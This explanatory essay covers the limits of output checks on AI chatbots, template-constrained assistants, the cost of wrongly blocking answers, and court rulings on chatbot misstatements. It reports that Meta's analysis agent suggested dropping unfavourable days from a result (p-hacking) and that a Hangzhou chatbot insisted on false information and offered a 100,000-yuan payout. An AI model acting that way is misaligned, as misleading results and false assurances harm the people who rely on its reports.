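Every check for an undecidable policy is wrong on infinitely many strings. If a check were wrong on only 1,000, someone could list them and reverse the verdict on each. That would make the check perfect, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A check that stops everything forbidden must therefore also stop infinitely many permitted answers. A judge model is a program too, so the same limit applies to it.

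A program can always determine whether an answer contains a phrase from a banned list. It reads the answer once and blocks the answer if a listed phrase appears. The shop can therefore enforce its rule against naming competitors perfectly, as long as the rule is only a list of names.

No program can correctly judge whether each statement of arithmetic is true or false. A program can easily work out half of £40, but arithmetic also includes statements about all numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", which nobody can confirm by trying every number. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no program can list all the true statements of arithmetic and no false ones. A perfect check would make such a list possible, because a program could run the check on every statement in turn and print the ones that pass.

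### What the theorem leaves open

Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound, this theorem gives no minimum error rate. The infinitely many mistakes could all be on strings no customer will ever see.

Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, a check exists that stops every forbidden answer and less than 1% of the others. The check uses a finite list of answers that covers more than 99% of what the assistant writes. It passes the permitted answers on the list and stops everything else. But when the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can sort every such list into permitted and forbidden answers.

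The theorem also doesn't apply to a model whose answers have a maximum length. There are only finitely many such answers, so a complete table of verdicts exists in principle, but even for 20-token replies it would be far too long to build.

Nor does the theorem help with a policy that is vague or out of date, because it takes the policy as given.

### Limiting what the model can write

Passing only listed answers is practical if the assistant has few possible answers. Suppose the shop's staff write 60 approved messages with gaps for dates and amounts. The model reads the customer's question and picks a message, and ordinary code fills the gaps from the order system: "Your order is 45 days old, so we can refund half the price, £20." The check only confirms that the text matches an approved message and that the numbers match the order. Neither the 90-day refund nor the "five working days" could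 be sent unless staff had approved it.

The model can still pick the wrong message, for example the one about disliked items when the shirt arrived torn. Staff have to answer any questions that the 60 messages don't.

Meta has built a more flexible system on this principle. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's employees analyse A/B tests. The model chooses which analyses to run and in what order, but ordinary code calculates every number the agent reports. The commands reject invalid requests, such as one for dates outside the test. The software releases a formal report only if every section has content and every table and chart traces back to an analysis tool. If anything is missing, the model has to repair the report.

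Daley and colleagues then connected the same agent to a question-and-answer forum, where it had no template to fill and no results to cite. A language model graded the answers, and correctness "dropped meaningfully". They consider this their clearest evidence that the constraints make the agent reliable. Their interpretation is plausible, but they give no figures, and the forum's questions may have been harder.

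A report can be misleading even if every figure in it is correct. In some sessions, Meta's agent suggested improving a result by leaving out the days with unfavourable readings. Some users asked whether any seven-day period showed a statistically significant effect. Statisticians call this p-hacking. If a change to a product does nothing, a test at the usual 5% level still finds an effect one time in 20, and someone who makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Meta now audits finished sessions for such requests.

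An assistant's actions are easier to control than its words. Amer and colleagues prove that software can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it can monitor and stop every action. The shop's payment system could therefore refuse any refund above the amount the policy allows, whatever the assistant has written. This protects the shop's money, but the customer has already read the assistant's promise.

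### A promise that someone can test

Amer and colleagues recommend that a company replace "our system will never do this" with a tolerated error rate for a stated use. They also want it to separate what it has proved from what it has measured and what it merely expects. These are four promises that the shop might make:

| Promise | How someone could test it |
|---|---|
| "Our assistant never gives wrong information." | One false answer disproves it, but no number of correct answers can prove it. |
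| "Our check is 99% accurate." | Nobody can test it until the shop defines accuracy and describes the answers it used. |
| "Every refund amount comes from our order system." | An engineer can read the code and try to make it send a different amount. |
| "In October, 6 of 3,000 refund answers gave a wrong amount or deadline." | An auditor can draw another sample and count again. |

The last promise still needs some detail. A full version might read: "In October, our assistant sent 40,000 answers to questions about refunds. Staff read a random sample of 3,000 without seeing the check's verdicts, and compared each one with the customer's order and the policy in force that day. Six of the 3,000 gave a wrong amount or deadline."

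That is an error rate of 0.2%, and the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.4%. Readers can also work out from the statement that about 80 customers probably got a wrong answer that month. If each of them was promised £20 too much, honouring those promises would cost about £1,600, which the shop could budget for.

The figure may not hold in December, when people return presents, so the shop should say when it will measure again. It should also publish the share of sound answers that the check stopped.

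### The harm of withholding a good answer

Companies often treat blocking an answer as the safe choice. Amer and colleagues argue that nobody can presume it is safe, because the blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy that someone needed. They don't measure this harm, and their theorem counts blocked strings without showing that any of them were useful.

But wrongly stopping an answer can do as much harm as sending a false one. Suppose a customer asks on day 60 whether she can still return a £40 shirt, and the correct answer is that she can get half the price back if she returns it that day. If the check stops this answer and staff reply the next day, she loses £20, as much as a customer who relied on a false promise of £20.

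In the earlier example, the Leiden detector stopped 157 faulty answers and 980 sound ones. As a rough comparison, if each faulty answer would have cost a customer £20, the check saved customers £3,140. It did them more harm than good if losing a sound answer cost them more than £3.20 on average. Losing one probably costs less than that when staff reply within minutes, and more when a deadline passes.

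Wrongly blocked answers are also harder to notice than false promises, which customers can screenshot. A customer who gets an apology instead of an answer can't know what the answer would have been. Amer and colleagues point out that telling users a filter exists doesn't tell them what they have lost, and recommend that people be able to challenge refusals as well as answers. The court cases below all concern answers that companies sent, so a company that looks only at its legal risk has a reason to block too much.

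### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In the best-known case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week, but the airline refused.

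Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

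The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. A company must take reasonable care to make its statements to customers accurate, and it is liable if it doesn't and a customer loses money by reasonably relying on an inaccurate statement. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot used generative AI or whether anything checked its answers.

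The claim depended on a lack of care, so evidence of a careful check might have helped the airline. But even a basic comparison with the linked page should have caught this answer, and a check that approved it would have been hard to defend.

The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The tribunal made two addition errors, each of which reduced Moffatt's damages by $10. By its own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.

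### German courts and the missing check

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW won a similar case in May 2026 at the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, against a clinic that offers beauty treatments. Someone had asked the clinic's chatbot whether the clinic's directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered that they were, and in later replies gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training. According to the clinic, the developers had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no such claim.

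After the association complained, the clinic added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and an output filter that suppresses the word "Facharzt", German for a specialist doctor. The court counted these fixes against the clinic, as proof that it controlled its chatbot and could have prevented the false answers before launch. A program can enforce the filter's rule perfectly, but the rule would also block a true answer about any colleague who does hold a specialist title.

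The clinic argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The court replied that many people place particular trust in a computer's answer, and that the clinic would hardly have used a chatbot if customers distrusted it.

The court mainly reasoned that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own commercial statements. That reasoning didn't depend on carelessness, so even a good check that missed the error would probably not have protected the clinic. The ruling wasn't final in June 2026, when CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) recorded that the clinic had permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

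Later in May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), issued a preliminary injunction against Google. The AI summaries above Google's search results had linked two publishers to fraud, although none of the web pages cited as sources made that connection. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements. It reasoned that Google could have compared the summaries with the source pages, which is what a grounding check does, and that Google hadn't done so even after the publishers complained.

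Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to check a statement doesn't remove responsibility for it, and that the summaries themselves gave no hint that they might be unreliable. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

### When warnings helped

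Warnings have helped companies that offer general-purpose chatbots. In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, and established within 90 minutes that it had done so here. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact.

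The court also took OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination as evidence against actual malice, the knowing or reckless falsehood that public figures have to prove in American defamation cases. An expert whom Walters didn't challenge had called those efforts "industry-leading". Walters also admitted that he had suffered no damage. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes the court's three reasons as independent, so OpenAI might have won without the warnings. Goldman thinks there is little to learn from a claim as weak as Walters's, and worries that OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

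The clearest case of checks protecting a company comes from China. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that a general chatbot gave a man named Liang false information about a university campus. The chatbot insisted the information was correct, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

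The Hangzhou court held that the chatbot's offer didn't bind the company and that Liang had no good reason to rely on it. It also found that the company had taken reasonable care, because the company had displayed prominent warnings and had shown that it used several layers of guardrails. The court considered it technically unfeasible to check the accuracy of everything a general chatbot writes, but it expects stricter review of harmful or illegal content and more protection in fields such as healthcare.

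This ruling and the Hamm ruling differ largely because the questions in Hamm were easier to predict. People can ask a general chatbot about anything, whereas the Hamm court thought it obvious that patients would ask about a doctor's qualifications. Customers of the shop will just as obviously ask about refunds, and the shop has the correct policy on file. So a line under the chat box telling customers to verify the answers would probably not excuse a false refund promise.

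Regulators have also accepted warnings. In April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed investigations into DeepSeek, Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI without finding an infringement. The companies agreed to place permanent warnings about hallucination below their chat windows. DeepSeek also committed to investing in reducing hallucinations, but not to an error rate that anyone could test. The authority recognised that current technology can't prevent hallucinations entirely.

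American law on a company's responsibility for its own chatbot is still unsettled. As of June, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) had found no American ruling in a case like Moffatt's or the Hamm one. In July, a court refused Google's request to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

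A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, and the records of a well-tested check could be relevant to both.
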